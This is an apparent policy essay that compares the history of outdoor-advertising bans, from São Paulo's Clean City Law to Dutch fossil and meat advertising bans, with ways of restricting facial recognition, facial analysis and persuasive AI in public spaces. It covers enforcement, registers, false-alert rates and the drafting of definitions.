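# What bans on outdoor advertising teach about restricting AI in public places

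## Advertising bans and AI in public places: the background

Outdoor advertising is advertising that people see as they move through public places, such as billboards, posters, painted walls, signs on buses and bus shelters, and digital screens in streets, stations and shopping centres. The trade also calls it out-of-home advertising. People who buy a magazine accept its advertisements, but people who pass a billboard haven't chosen to see it and may have to take another road to avoid it. Partly for that reason, some governments have restricted outdoor advertising more severely than print advertising. Hawaii outlawed billboards in the 1920s, three more US states followed, and in 2007 São Paulo, a city of more than eleven million people, began to clear almost all outdoor advertising from its streets.

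Artificial intelligence is now used in the same streets and stations. Cameras compare faces with police lists, some advertising screens estimate the age and sex of whoever stands in front of them, and software can hold a conversation meant to sell something or change someone's mind. People who want limits on these systems can learn from the long record of advertising bans, which shows how governments write, pass and enforce limits, how they defend them in court, and how the limits weaken over time.

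### Who earns from outdoor advertising

Outdoor advertising can earn money for anyone who owns a surface that many people pass. Henry Sampson, a British journalist who published a history of advertising in 1874, observed that anyone with a blank wall on a busy street could do good business with an advertisement contractor, as Places Journal's *The Stealthy Politics of Urban Advertising* recounts. Companies called operators now do the contractor's job. They secure sites, build the structures and sell the space to advertisers. The French firm JCDecaux is the largest in the world, and the American company Clear Channel Outdoor is also among the biggest. Markets tend to have a few large operators. In Brazil the top five control about 63 per cent of out-of-home advertising sales, according to Emerging Europe's *Out of sight*, and one of them, Eletromidia, runs some 66,000 digital panels in malls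 and metro stations.

Cities also earn money from outdoor advertising, usually through a street furniture contract, in which a company supplies bus shelters, clocks or toilets in return for the right to sell advertising on them. An early version dates from 1854, when the printer Ernst Litfaß introduced advertising columns to Berlin and promoted them as structures that could also hold a water fountain, a newsstand or a urinal. Few of the columns did anything except carry posters, according to Places Journal, and his early monopoly made him rich. JCDecaux won a similar deal in São Paulo in 2012, five years after the city's advertising ban took effect, with a 25-year concession for 1,000 digital clocks that carry advertising.

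This income gives governments a financial interest in the exceptions to their own bans. Maine forbids billboards, but since 2011 it has let municipalities put up advertising at publicly owned bus stops if they spend the revenue on transport. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to State Facilities* (2026), which the governor signed into law in June, lets the state's stadium authority lease naming rights and pays the advertising revenue into a stadium development fund.

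### Why governments restrict it

The oldest reason for restricting outdoor advertising is its appearance. Posters covered so much of Victorian London that critics saw them as a sign of a city out of control. Local councils then did the most to bring about national controls in Britain, according to *The Control of Outdoor Advertising, Amenity, and Urban Governance in Britain, 1893–1962* (2020). They argued that citizens had a right to "amenity", the pleasantness and character of a place. Gilberto Kassab, the mayor who proposed São Paulo's ban, called billboards visual pollution and grouped them with water, air and noise pollution. He said he began with billboards because they were the most conspicuous kind of pollution, according to NYC Global Partners' *Best Practice* (2011).

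Places that depend on tourism also have an economic argument for protecting their appearance. Maine's sign law, *Maine Traveler Information Services*, opens with the legislature's findings that scenery had brought tourists, residents and industry to the state, that scattered advertising damaged this economic base, and that the number and size of the signs endangered road users. Road safety has since become a main objection to digital signs. In 2026, when Hawaii's legislature considered allowing them near the Honolulu stadium, Harding and Welch (2026) objected in *Billboards mar isle vistas, character* that bright, changing images would face drivers already coping with merging lanes and freeway ramps. Both run The Outdoor Circle, the group that campaigned for Hawaii's original ban, so they write as advocates.

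Health and climate arguments for restricting outdoor advertising concern the product being advertised. In the postwar decades, American advertisers filled poor neighbourhoods with posters for cigarettes and liquor. Amsterdam has banned advertisements for petrol cars and flights. Arguments about health or climate support banning only some advertisements and give no reason to object to a theatre poster, whereas arguments about appearance lead towards banning all billboards, because a billboard blocks the view whatever it advertises.

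Critics have also objected that outdoor advertising takes people's attention without their consent. In 1912 the French press agent Désiré Hémet wrote that flashing signs forced the eyes of passers-by to "submit to work they have not consented to". A century later the New York writer Jeremiah Moss similarly objected that the screens on the city's new advertising kiosks broke into his thoughts and violated his right to keep his attention where he wanted it. Legislators have seldom used this argument to justify a ban, but it applies to AI more easily than the argument about protecting scenery does.

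### Four ways to restrict it

An outright ban forbids commercial outdoor advertising in an area, whatever it advertises, but every such law makes an exception for on-premises signs, the ones a business puts on its own building or land. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Where and when permitted*, the central section of that state's sign law, has nineteen numbered exceptions, including signs on vehicles, election signs, stadium scoreboards and any billboard already standing on 8 July 1965. In Vermont, opponents of the ban asked how lost tourists would find their way, so legislators agreed that the state would post small, uniform signs for local businesses while billboards were phased out over five years (VTDigger, *Vermont's billboard ban followed a winding road to passage*, 2021).

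A category ban forbids advertising only for specified products. Amsterdam bans advertisements for petrol cars and flights, and The Hague has a similar ban on fossil fuel advertisements. The operator keeps its billboards, and the city keeps its contract income unless the excluded advertisers are hard to replace. A category ban is therefore cheaper to adopt than an outright ban, but officials must judge what each advertisement is for.

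Other governments have banned only new signs. Chennai, in India, barred new billboards in 2009. The New Rules Project's *Billboard Bans and Controls* lists Rhode Island and Oregon as states that prohibited new billboards, and the Texas cities of Hurst and Grand Prairie did the same, according to EBSCO's *Billboards and Censorship* (2019). Banning only new signs spares a government the cost of removing existing ones. It also makes the remaining billboards scarcer and probably more valuable to their owners, who then have more reason to fight to keep them.

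Finally, a city can decline to renew a contract. In 2014 Éric Piolle, the Green mayor of Grenoble, France, refused to extend the city's agreement with JCDecaux, and by the middle of 2015 workers had taken down 326 advertising signs, 64 of them billboards. The city did not need a ban because it was acting as a landlord. However, this works only for sites the city controls, and a later mayor can just as easily sign a new contract.

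Some dates in the table below need explanation. The Outdoor Circle has dated Hawaii's law to both 1926, in its *Oahu Sign Regulations* (2017), and 1927, in the column by Harding and Welch. Time magazine also gave 1927 when it reported on Vermont's vote in 1968. Lists usually date Alaska's ban to 1998, when 72 per cent of voters approved a ballot measure against billboards, but the territorial legislature had already banned roadside advertising in 1949, as Scenic America's *Honoring Alaska's Billboard Ban* (2022) notes. The 1998 measure restored criminal penalties and repealed a recent law that had allowed a new class of tourist signs, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Measure 5, Prohibit Billboards Measure (1998)*. The table also includes Geneva, where a proposed ban was defeated.

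| Place | Date | Scope | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1927 | Outright ban, on-premises signs exempt | In force; legislators debated digital signs near the stadium in 2026 |
| Vermont | 1968 | Outright ban on signs visible from the road, on-premises and official signs exempt | In force |
| Maine | Signed 1977, in effect 1978 | Outright ban on signs visible from the road, on-premises and official signs exempt | In force; exceptions for bus stops (2011) and sports grounds (2023) |
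| Alaska | 1949, renewed by voters in 1998 | Outright ban along highways | In force; exceptions for some bus shelters and benches |
| São Paulo | Passed 2006, in effect 2007 | Outright ban, small shop signs exempt | In force; in 2026 the city's landscape commission cleared four buildings for LED panels |
| Chennai | 2009 | New hoardings only | Later status unclear |
| Grenoble | 2014 | Contract with JCDecaux not renewed | Hoardings gone by mid-2015; the mayor who took office in 2026 has turned to shop signs |
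| Geneva | 2023 | Proposed ban on commercial advertising in public space | Voters rejected it |
| The Hague | 2025 | Category ban: fossil fuels | A court upheld it in 2025 |
| Amsterdam | By 2026 | Category ban, including petrol cars and flights | In force |

### The AI systems in question

Facial recognition software compares a face with stored faces to confirm or discover who a person is. A passport gate confirms a traveller's identity by checking their face against one photograph. Identifying an unknown person is harder and more contested, because the software must search a whole collection of faces for a match. Live facial recognition, which EU law calls "real-time remote biometric identification", uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police forces use it on streets and at large events, and some shops use it to spot people whom staff have listed as thieves.

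Facial analysis is the wider term for software that draws information from a face, such as identity, age, sex, attention or apparent mood. Much of this software does not identify anyone. Advertising companies use it for audience measurement, the counting and classifying of people who look at a screen, often with a camera built into the screen. An operator can then tell an advertiser how many women under forty looked at an advertisement and for how long, or change the advertisement when a different sort of person walks up.

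Persuasive AI writes, chooses or speaks messages meant to change what a person believes or does, and can adapt them to that person. Unlike a printed poster, which makes the same argument to everyone, a talking screen in a shop or station could try one argument, take in the reply and try another. Researchers have measured the effects of this kind of persuasion in online conversations. It is the newest of these systems in public places, but much of the equipment it needs is already there. New York's LinkNYC kiosks, which a consortium called CityBridge began installing in 2015 to replace old payphones, offer free wi-fi and calls and earn money from illuminated advertisements. They also contain cameras and microphones, so persuasive AI might be added to them without putting anything new on the pavement.

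### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The kiosks show why billboards can be compared with AI. In both cases a company subjects people to something they cannot easily avoid while they are in a shared place for their own reasons. On this point the argument for restricting AI is arguably stronger, because a pedestrian can look away from a billboard but has to cover their face to avoid being recognised by a camera. Both also produce private income from places the public owns or uses, often under a contract with the city, and both have an organised industry that has fought restrictions. Clear Channel Outdoor sued São Paulo on constitutional grounds and lost, and billboard companies in Vermont called the proposed ban "communist". Makers of facial recognition have also lobbied against limits on it.

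The comparison between outdoor advertising and AI fails most seriously on visibility. Legislators wrote the billboard laws around what a passer-by can see. The Vermont General Assembly defined outdoor advertising as a sign "visible from a highway or other public right-of-way", and Maine's legislators defined "visible" as something a person of normal eyesight can see without aid. Anyone driving past can notice a breach and report it. But nobody can tell by looking whether a camera in a kiosk is recording, counting heads or identifying people. LinkNYC assured the public that its cameras were "turned off by default", but a New Yorker standing in front of one could not check this by looking.

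Billboards also change little once they are built, so Hawaii could exempt those standing on a given day in 1965, and Vermont could exempt signs that were lawful before 23 March 1968. A similar exemption for cameras would be of little use, because a software update can turn a device that counted people into one that recognises them, with no outward change. Sign regulators have faced a milder form of this problem when owners convert painted billboards to digital ones, though neighbours can see that work being done. Austin, Texas, restricted such conversions, and the US Supreme Court upheld the restriction in 2022.

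A billboard is mostly speech, and American courts have protected commercial speech to some degree since the 1970s. In December 1980 a federal appeals court struck down Maine's billboard law insofar as it barred noncommercial messages on highway signs, and the legislature had to rewrite it, as the preamble to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Bring the Maine Traveler Information Services Act into Conformity* (1981) records. A ban on facial analysis should face a weaker free-speech objection, because a person whose face is scanned receives no message. A ban on persuasive AI would face nearly the same objection as a billboard ban, because persuasive AI produces messages.

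Restrictions on billboards and on live facial recognition also differ in who opposes them. When cities restricted billboards, they were regulating companies and at worst lost some of their own revenue. The police are often the ones using live facial recognition, so a city council considering a ban has to argue with its own officers, who talk about wanted suspects and missing children rather than profits. An ugly billboard does a little damage to everyone who passes it, while a false match can lead the police to stop someone who has done nothing. That person has a far stronger grievance than a motorist has against a billboard, but people who are never stopped may not notice the harm.

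## Finding out what is installed

São Paulo's billboards were huge and stood beside main roads, yet estimates of how many there were in 2006 differ. When the city council passed the Clean City Law that September, Brazzil's *São Paulo, Brazil, Bans Billboards and Bus and Cab Ads* reported 13,000, about 8,000 of them irregular. Rohter (2006), in *Streets Are Paved With Neon’s Glare, and City Calls a Halt*, gave the same total and added that advertising companies generally admitted most were illegal. City officials later told NYC Global Partners that there had been 15,000 billboards, more than 16,000 signs and 1,300 towering metal panels. Figueira Neto and Aquino (2010), in *Bens que vêm para males*, cited an estimate of 5,700 legal billboards and about 15,000 illegal ones, more than 20,000 in total.

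Some of the disagreement comes from the word "outdoor", which Brazilian advertisers use only for a poster nine metres by three. They put neon, electronic panels and advertisements on the sides of buildings in a separate category. The industry also had a reason to count low. Pedro Cintra, who spoke for the billboard companies' association, told the environmental news site ((o))eco (*Faxina geral*) that the city had about 5,500 billboards. He said the municipal register held more than 7 million street plates, shop signs, banners and other notices, so billboards could hardly be the main problem. His figure is close to the number of legal billboards, 5,700, so he was probably leaving out the illegal ones.

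### The register and the Sepex agreement

The register Cintra mentioned was the Cadastro de Anúncios, or Cadan. Every advertisement needed a Cadan number and had to display it, and officials asked residents to report any billboard without one. Owners got round this easily. According to Figueira Neto and Aquino, some put one genuine number on several billboards, some invented a number, and others displayed none. Residents could see when a number was missing, but they needed access to the register to catch a copied one.

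Early in either 2005 or 2006, while Kassab's predecessor José Serra was mayor, the city made an agreement with Sepex, the trade body of the outdoor advertising companies, for a clean-up that would run until 20 March. The two sides would meet every ten days to plan the work, and the city's district offices would take down whatever the companies left standing. By the time ((o))eco reported on it, companies had removed 140 irregular billboards since the start of January, less than 2 per cent of the 8,000 in Brazzil's count. At 140 a month, removing all 8,000 would have taken nearly five years, and Sepex complained that new advertisements often went up on the cleared sites.

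The city could do little to speed this up. Moacir Rosado, the military police major in charge of visual pollution, said his staff could remove a billboard only from public land. If it stood on private land, or if the company went to court, they had to wait for the case to end. Meanwhile they pasted black strips reading "Propaganda Irregular" across billboards on Avenida Faria Lima to show that they were paying attention. The fine was 1,000 reais per billboard. Rosado admitted that his department was so short of equipment that it had to choose between cutting a tree and taking down a billboard.

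### Did the city ban everything because it could not tell what was legal?

Kassab made a similar point, telling Rohter that a city of 11 million could hardly find the people and equipment to determine what was legal, so "we decided to go all the way". He also said that the advertising companies had never complied with any agreement, which was a slight exaggeration given the 140 removals.

Kassab's official justification to the council was instead that the existing rules were complex, too detailed in places and hard to apply (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, *PL 379-2006 Justificativa*, 2006). He did not mention illegal signs. But his bill (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, *Projeto de Lei 01-0379/2006*, 2006) relied on the distinction between regular and irregular advertisements that he had told Rohter was so hard to draw. Owners of irregular advertisements had to remove them at once, while owners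 of regular ones had 30 days. The housing department also had 30 days to publish every advertising licence with its Cadan number, company and expiry date. These terms may have changed, because the council passed its own substitute text (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, *Lei nº 14.223*, 2006). Still, Kassab's staff evidently thought they had a list of legal billboards to publish.

The city lacked the capacity to keep the list current and act on it. For *Primeiras aproximações críticas às políticas de controle de anúncios na paisagem urbana*, Casarin and Santiago (2013) interviewed seven people from the city government, the advertising trade and other interested groups. They learned that under the old law a company could legally put up a sign temporarily if the city had not answered its application. In *Políticas para gerenciamento da mídia exterior na paisagem urbana*, which drew on nine interviews,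 Casarin and Santiago (2015) again found that the city could not keep up with licensing and inspection and that companies took advantage of this.

Figueira Neto and Aquino agree with that diagnosis but oppose the ban. They call it a confession that the city's inspectors had failed, and argue that proper inspection would have been enough. As a precedent they cite 1977, when the companies' own association took down 7,000 of the city's 12,000 billboards without government help. The precedent is weak, because by their own figures nearly three quarters of billboards were illegal again by 2006.

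So Kassab's explanation holds up as a point about staff and legal powers. The outright ban solved both problems, because people could tell that a billboard was illegal without checking the register. "When you prohibit everything, society itself becomes your partner in enforcing the law," he told Rohter. A city that wants to limit facial analysis can't rely on residents in the same way, because they can't see the software.

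### How software reads a face

Facial analysis begins with detection. A neural network trained on photographs with the faces marked searches each video frame and draws a rectangle around anything it classifies as a face. The software usually then rotates and resizes the image inside the rectangle to put the eyes in a standard position. An owner who wants only a head count needs no further analysis.

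Next, another network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, known as an embedding or a template. FaceNet, which researchers at Google published in 2015, produces 128 numbers for each face. No single number stands for anything like the length of the nose. The researchers trained the network on sets of three photographs, two of the same person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n), and adjusted it until as many sets as possible satisfied this condition:

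‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Here f(a) is the list for photograph a, the double bars measure the distance between two lists, and α is a safety margin. Two photographs of one person must produce lists that are closer together, by that margin, than the lists of two different people. A network trained this way also works on people who were not in the training photographs, so the owner only has to store one list to recognise a new person.

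At a passport gate, the software then measures the distance between the traveller's list of numbers and the list from the passport photograph, and accepts the match if the distance is below a threshold. In live facial recognition, it compares each passer-by with every entry on a watchlist, so the chance of a false alert grows with the length of the watchlist. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a watchlist of 1,000 people will produce a false alert for roughly one passer-by in 1,000. The operator can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alerts, but the software will then miss more of the people who are on the watchlist.

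Software can estimate age or sex without a stored face to compare with. A classifier, a network trained on labelled photographs, gives a probability for each category. Software estimates attention from the direction of the head and eyes and how many seconds a person faces the screen. It estimates mood by sorting expressions under labels such as happy or surprised, which is the least reliable step. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what people feel, so "happy" in an audience report means at best that somebody appeared to smile.

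### What a screen stores: Cadillac Fairview

Companies seldom let outsiders see how their audience measurement works. The fullest public account comes from an investigation of Cadillac Fairview, one of the largest owners of shopping centres in North America, by the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia. In July 2018 someone posted a photograph on Reddit of a display screen at the Chinook Centre in Calgary that was accidentally showing lines of code containing the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". Journalists reported on it, and the commissioners opened their inquiries.

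The screens were touch-screen directories that helped visitors find shops, but their software did the same job as audience measurement in an advertising panel. Cadillac Fairview's contractor, Mappedin, ran it in 12 shopping centres from 31 May to 31 July 2018, after a test in 2017, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020). The software detected each face, gave it a random identifying number and held the picture for a few milliseconds before overwriting it. In that time, FaceNet computed its list of numbers and a classifier estimated age and sex.

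The classifier gave one visitor a 54 per cent probability of being aged 38 to 43, a 33 per cent probability of being 48 to 53, and a 90 per cent probability of being male. Its eight age bands had gaps between them, so it could only put a 35-year-old in the wrong band. The commissioners did not measure how often the estimates were right. The best age estimator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested in 2024 was off by about three years on average on good photographs.

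Cadillac Fairview told the investigators that it kept only anonymous estimates of age and sex. The investigators copied data from a directory at the company's headquarters, then obtained Mappedin's database from a decommissioned server. For each detection, the database held the age and sex estimates, identifying numbers for the directory, camera and face, the shopping centre's name, the time, and a list of numbers describing the face. It held 5,061,324 of these lists. The number of people detected is unknown, because anyone who walked away and came back received a new identifying number. The headline of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020) is slightly wrong, because the software had overwritten the images and kept the lists. However, Mappedin still had sixteen hour-long videos from a calibration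 exercise, three with sound.

Neither company could explain why the lists existed. Mappedin said the programmer responsible had left, and Cadillac Fairview said it had not known about the database. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found no evidence that anyone had used the lists to identify shoppers. But a watchlist system compares the kind of lists that FaceNet produces.

Visitors had almost no way of noticing the cameras, which sat behind protective glass at the edge of the screen. Mappedin had fitted them before there was any software to run them, so the directories looked the same when it switched them on. Stickers on the doors of the Toronto Eaton Centre told people that the company recorded video for their "safety and security". The sentence about predicting visitors' demographics was in the middle of a 5,000-word privacy policy, and when investigators asked a guest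 services employee for a copy, the request caused confusion. Cadillac Fairview had stopped using the software in July 2018 and later deleted the lists, apart from what the law required it to keep. It maintained throughout that it had not collected personal information, and refused to promise that it would ask for shoppers' express consent if it started again. The advertising screens with cameras that ViaQuatro installed on a São Paulo metro line in 2018 led to a court case.

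### False alerts in a crowd

Errors matter much more when software identifies people than when it guesses their age for an advertiser. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 people walk past police cameras in a day and that 5 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of listed people and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 others. On average, it would raise 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alerts a day and 49,995 × 0.001, or about 50, false ones. Only about one alert in twelve would be correct, because unlisted people outnumber listed ones by about 10,000 to one.

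The table shows that the result depends heavily on the false alert rate. It keeps the other figures fixed, but in practice a stricter threshold would also lower the share of listed people detected.

| False alert rate | Expected false alerts | Expected true alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 35% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 84% |
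| 1 in 300,000 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 96% |

The lower three rows are close to rates reported in Britain. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the live system that London's Metropolitan Police use. The system detected 89 per cent of listed people and gave about one false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000, and one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The last row is roughly the rate the Metropolitan Police reported from the street for the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. That is far better than the worked example, but it counts only alerts that officers judged to be wrong and leaves out listed people who walked past undetected. Eight of the 10 false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate for each group, but the pattern fits other evidence.

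Some of that evidence concerns the software British police use to search stored custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of it by the National Physical Laboratory. At one of the lower thresholds, searches produced false matches for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. The test did not cover live facial recognition, and a stricter threshold narrows the gap, but the results show how much an error rate depends on a setting that the operator chooses and can change in a moment.

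### Registers, contracts and declarations

An inventory of facial analysis therefore has to list the software, the threshold, the size of any watchlist and the data the owner keeps, as well as the positions of cameras. Governments have three main ways of collecting this information, and in 2026 all three leave large gaps.

Public registers are the most developed way of finding out what is installed. Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened an online register of their own AI systems in 2020, and the Dutch national register of government algorithms had more than 1,000 entries by 2025. Britain made publication compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but by January 2025 departments had published only 33 records, which members of Parliament criticised. These registers cover what public bodies use, so a private company such as Cadillac Fairview would not have appeared in any of them.

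The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a wider database. Companies that supply high-risk systems and public authorities that use them will have to register them there. However, a private shopping centre that buys such a system has no general duty to register its use, and police entries go into a section that the public cannot read. As passed, the Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

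Procurement records can fill some of the gaps. A city that signs a street furniture contract has the specification on file, and residents or journalists can often obtain it. But contracts describe equipment better than software. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Cadillac Fairview's agreement with Mappedin mentioned webcams but not the software that analysed faces. Sales material may reveal more, because a company that sells audience figures has to tell advertisers it has them.

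A government can also require owners to declare what they have. When San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition in 2019, it gave them 60 days to list the surveillance technology they already owned. Since 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues to post a sign at the entrance if they collect biometric identifiers such as face data. San Francisco's list leaves out private companies, and New York's signs are spread across thousands of entrances. Declarations also depend on owners knowing what they have. If Cadillac Fairview really was unaware of the database, it could have answered honestly and still left out five million face records.

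São Paulo's later rules for shop signs could be a model for a register of cameras. Under the decree that applied the Clean City Law, published by the Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, a licence lasts indefinitely but lapses if the owner changes the sign's characteristics, size or supporting structure. The system then moves the entry to a file of irregular signs, where it stays until the owner removes the sign or gets a new licence. A camera's entry could likewise lapse whenever the owner changes the software or the threshold. But somebody would have to find out about each change, and software changes far more often than shop signs do, so a city that couldn't keep up with billboard applications would soon have a backlog of cameras too.

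## Deciding what the ban covers

São Paulo could remove an altered shop sign from its register because its lawmakers had already defined what counted as a sign. A city that wants to limit facial analysis has to define which software its rules cover, and owners will look for the cheapest way around that definition.

### The Clean City Law as drafted

São Paulo's law defines a sign (*anúncio*) very broadly, as any visual communication visible from a public street. It divides signs into three classes. Indicative signs identify a business on its own premises. Advertising signs carry publicity anywhere else. Special signs serve cultural, educational, electoral or real-estate purposes. A single sentence then bans advertising signs on every plot in the city, public or private. Special signs are allowed within tight limits. For example, a "to let" board may measure no more than 1 m², and election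 material must come down within 15 days of the vote.

A separate article bans signs in rivers, parks and streets, and on lamp posts, pylons, hydrants, trees, traffic signs, bridges, the blank side walls of buildings, and vehicles other than lorries that carry goods. The rules for bus shelters and other street furniture came in a later law, and the council's list of street furniture includes advertising panels. Thirteen kinds of thing don't count as signs, including the names of buildings, theatre posters on the theatre, credit card logos up to 0.09 m², and a plate of up to 0.04 m² announcing that a security company monitors the premises.

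The law sets the size limit for shop signs in three fixed bands. Summaries usually give it as 1.5 m² for every 10 metres of frontage, which produces a very different limit for most buildings.

| Frontage | Usual account | Limit in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.75 m² | 1.5 m² |
| 10 m | 1.5 m² | 4 m² |
| 50 m | 7.5 m² | 4 m² |
| 99 m | 14.85 m² | 4 m² |
| 100 m | 15 m² | Two signs of 10 m² each, 40 m apart |

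A property with less than 100 metres of street frontage gets one sign, which all the businesses at that address must share, though a corner building may have one on each street. No part of the sign may be more than five metres above the ground.

How inspectors measure a sign matters nearly as much as the size limit. Município de São Paulo's *Decreto nº 47.950* (2006), which implements the law, counts a name on a panel at the size of the whole panel, but counts letters and logos fixed straight to the wall only at the size of the outline around each group. A name measuring 2 metres by 0.5 and a logo 0.5 metres square therefore count as 1.25 m² on a bare wall, which is within a small shop's limit. On a panel 4 metres by 1, they count as 4 m², which exceeds it. This method rewards owners for leaving façades uncovered, in line with one of the law's stated aims, which was to make façades visible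 again.

### A metre behind the glass

The council also had to decide when a sign inside a building counted as visible from the street, and it set the limit at one metre from a window or other opening to the outside. A sign further inside is legal, however large or bright. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Lei Cidade Limpa* (2007), a booklet from city hall, told shopkeepers to move window posters and door banners inside, because advertising a metre indoors no longer counted as advertising under the law. This did little harm when the advertisements were paper, but shops later put bright screens just past the one-metre line, where people on the pavement could see them almost as well as if they hung on the glass.

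Companies also got back on to the blank side walls by commissioning murals. The law bans advertising on these walls but allows cultural signs for up to 30 days if they are part of a cultural programme or a plan to beautify the city. City bodies decide how much space the sponsor gets. A mural that doesn't name its sponsor is harder to classify. If a drinks company pays for a mural of a beach party in its house colours, an official has to judge whether the picture is art or advertising, and measuring it doesn't settle the question.

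To handle unforeseen cases, the council gave the CPPU, the city's landscape commission, power to set the terms for new technologies and unusual projects. The decree also let the commission approve, case by case, signs that had distinctive graphics or had become part of their neighbourhood. Such powers let a city respond to new ways around a ban without passing another law, but a commission can also use them to allow exceptions.

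### Lists of products in The Hague and Amsterdam

The two Dutch cities kept their billboards but banned some of the advertising on them. Gemeente Den Haag (2024), the municipality of The Hague, defined fossil advertising as advertising for fossil fuels, flying holidays, air tickets, gas contracts, "grey" electricity contracts (power from fossil sources), cruises, and cars with a fossil-fuel or hybrid engine. The city bans displaying it where the public can see it, except for names, logos and advertisements at or right beside the premises where the business operates, and signposts on business parks. A court upheld the ban the next year (*Hague court upholds a municipal ban on fossil fuel ads*, 2025).

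Gerritsen, the Party for the Animals councillor who sponsored the ban, started from a wider definition. Her proposal, *Stunt niet met het Klimaat* (2024), borrowed it from campaigners who had written it for Amsterdam on behalf of 51 organisations. It covered flight advertising by anyone, even a supermarket or an embassy. It also covered "issue and image" advertising by oil companies, airlines and airports, which promotes the company or its opinions without offering a product. Gerritsen recommended leaving out advertising by and for fossil companies to make the ban safer in law, but her draft by-law still included it, and also banned meat advertising. The council adopted neither provision. IamExpat's *The Hague passes law to ban fossil fuel-related ads in public spaces* confirms that general brand advertising is still legal, so an airline can put its name on a bus shelter if it doesn't offer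 a flight.

The council also left out the penalty. According to Gemeente Den Haag's *Voorstel van het college inzake Verordening tot wijziging APV fossiele reclame* (2024), the city had amended its general by-law after Gerritsen submitted her proposal, so her article numbers no longer matched. The executive proposed a correction in November 2024, to take effect on 2 January 2025, one day after the ban.

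Amsterdam's ban is also narrower than the one councillors first proposed. Their proposal of April 2024 covered all food of animal origin, including cheese, and they asked the city to look into advertising for fast fashion (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op initiatiefvoorstel ‘Stop Reclame die bijdraagt aan de Klimaatcrisis’*, 2025). The by-law the council passed in January 2026 covers fossil products and meat. Gemeente Amsterdam (2026) defined meat advertising as advertising evidently meant to promote products whose appearance, name or other features make it evident that they consist wholly or partly of dead animals intended for people to eat. The explanatory note includes "mixed" advertisements, so a poster for a range of cars counts as fossil advertising if one model burns petrol, and a poster for several pizzas counts as meat advertising if one has meat on it. Shops may still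 advertise on and near their own premises.

The ban took effect on 1 May 2026, and by early June Burger King was advertising a grilled patty that looked like beef on Amsterdam's bus stops. The small print described it as suitable for vegetarians. Anke Bakker, one of the ban's two sponsors, called this misleading and pointed to the word "appearance" in the by-law, according to NL Times' *Burger King pushing Amsterdam meat advert ban with veggie lookalike grilled patty* (2026). Her reading is possible, but so is Burger King's. The by-law covers products that evidently consist of dead animals, and this one contains none, so appearance may matter only as evidence of what a product contains. If appearance is enough, the ban also covers advertisements for food the city would like people to switch to. If only the ingredients count, a burger chain can advertise meatless burgers that look like beef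 and sell beef ones at the counter. The city will not fine anyone before January 2027, so the question may stay open for a while.

Haarlem, a city west of Amsterdam, tried to settle such disputes in advance. The papers for its 2026 bus shelter contract, which include Gemeente Haarlem's *Aanbestedingsleidraad Abri's en vrijstaande reclamevitrines* (2026), have an appendix, *Toelichting uitleg reclameverbod*, that lists about forty borderline advertisements and gives a ruling on most of them. An oil company may advertise its wind farms, but an airline may not run a brand campaign, and the table includes no reason. A travel agent may show the Canary Islands but may not advertise an eight-day trip to New York, because nobody can get there without a plane or a ship. Clothes that arrived by container ship may be advertised if the picture doesn't show the ship. Advertisements for beer clarified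 with gelatine are allowed, those for chicken soup aren't, and insect protein doesn't legally count as meat. A hamburger is allowed if it is clearly a meat substitute, but a pizza topped with something that looks like salami is allowed only if the poster clearly shows a vegetarian alternative. The operator of the bus shelters has to prove that a product contains no meat.

Arnhem's wording (Gemeente Arnhem, 2026) covers meat, fish, and products in which the maker has "expressly" used them. That probably excludes sweets with gelatine, but someone will still have to decide whether it covers soup.

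### Banning only new structures

A third approach is to regulate signs regardless of their message. On 26 October 2026 the town board of Windsor, Colorado, approved on first reading a code that would ban new billboards, pole signs and roof signs. The NoCo Herald's *Windsor advances ban on new billboards, pole and roof signs* (2026), an article that AI generated from council papers, reports that staff expected final adoption in December. The planners regulate size, lighting and structure, so inspectors will not need to consider what a sign advertises. They wanted to comply with *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 US Supreme Court decision that made it very hard for towns to treat signs differently according to their content.

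The hard part of this kind of ban is deciding when an old sign counts as a new one. Windsor decides this mostly by percentage. Existing signs may stay, but a sign with damage above 50 per cent of its replacement cost would have to meet the new standards if the owner wants to put it back up. An old freestanding or wall sign would also have to be removed if the owner spends at least half the building's value on renovating it, or leaves the property unused for 90 days in a row. Owners haven't had time to get round these rules, but the obvious way is to repair early and in stages, so that no single job reaches half.

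### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A broad rule is easier to apply, but it forbids harmless things. São Paulo's ban on advertising signs covers both a 27-square-metre beer advertisement and a poster for a school fair on a neighbour's fence, unless the poster qualifies as a special sign. The council had to write thirteen exclusions to avoid banning building names and danger notices. A narrow rule avoids this problem but encourages relabelling. Burger King kept the same picture after changing the recipe, and under The Hague's rule an airline could still show its plane if it left out the ticket price.

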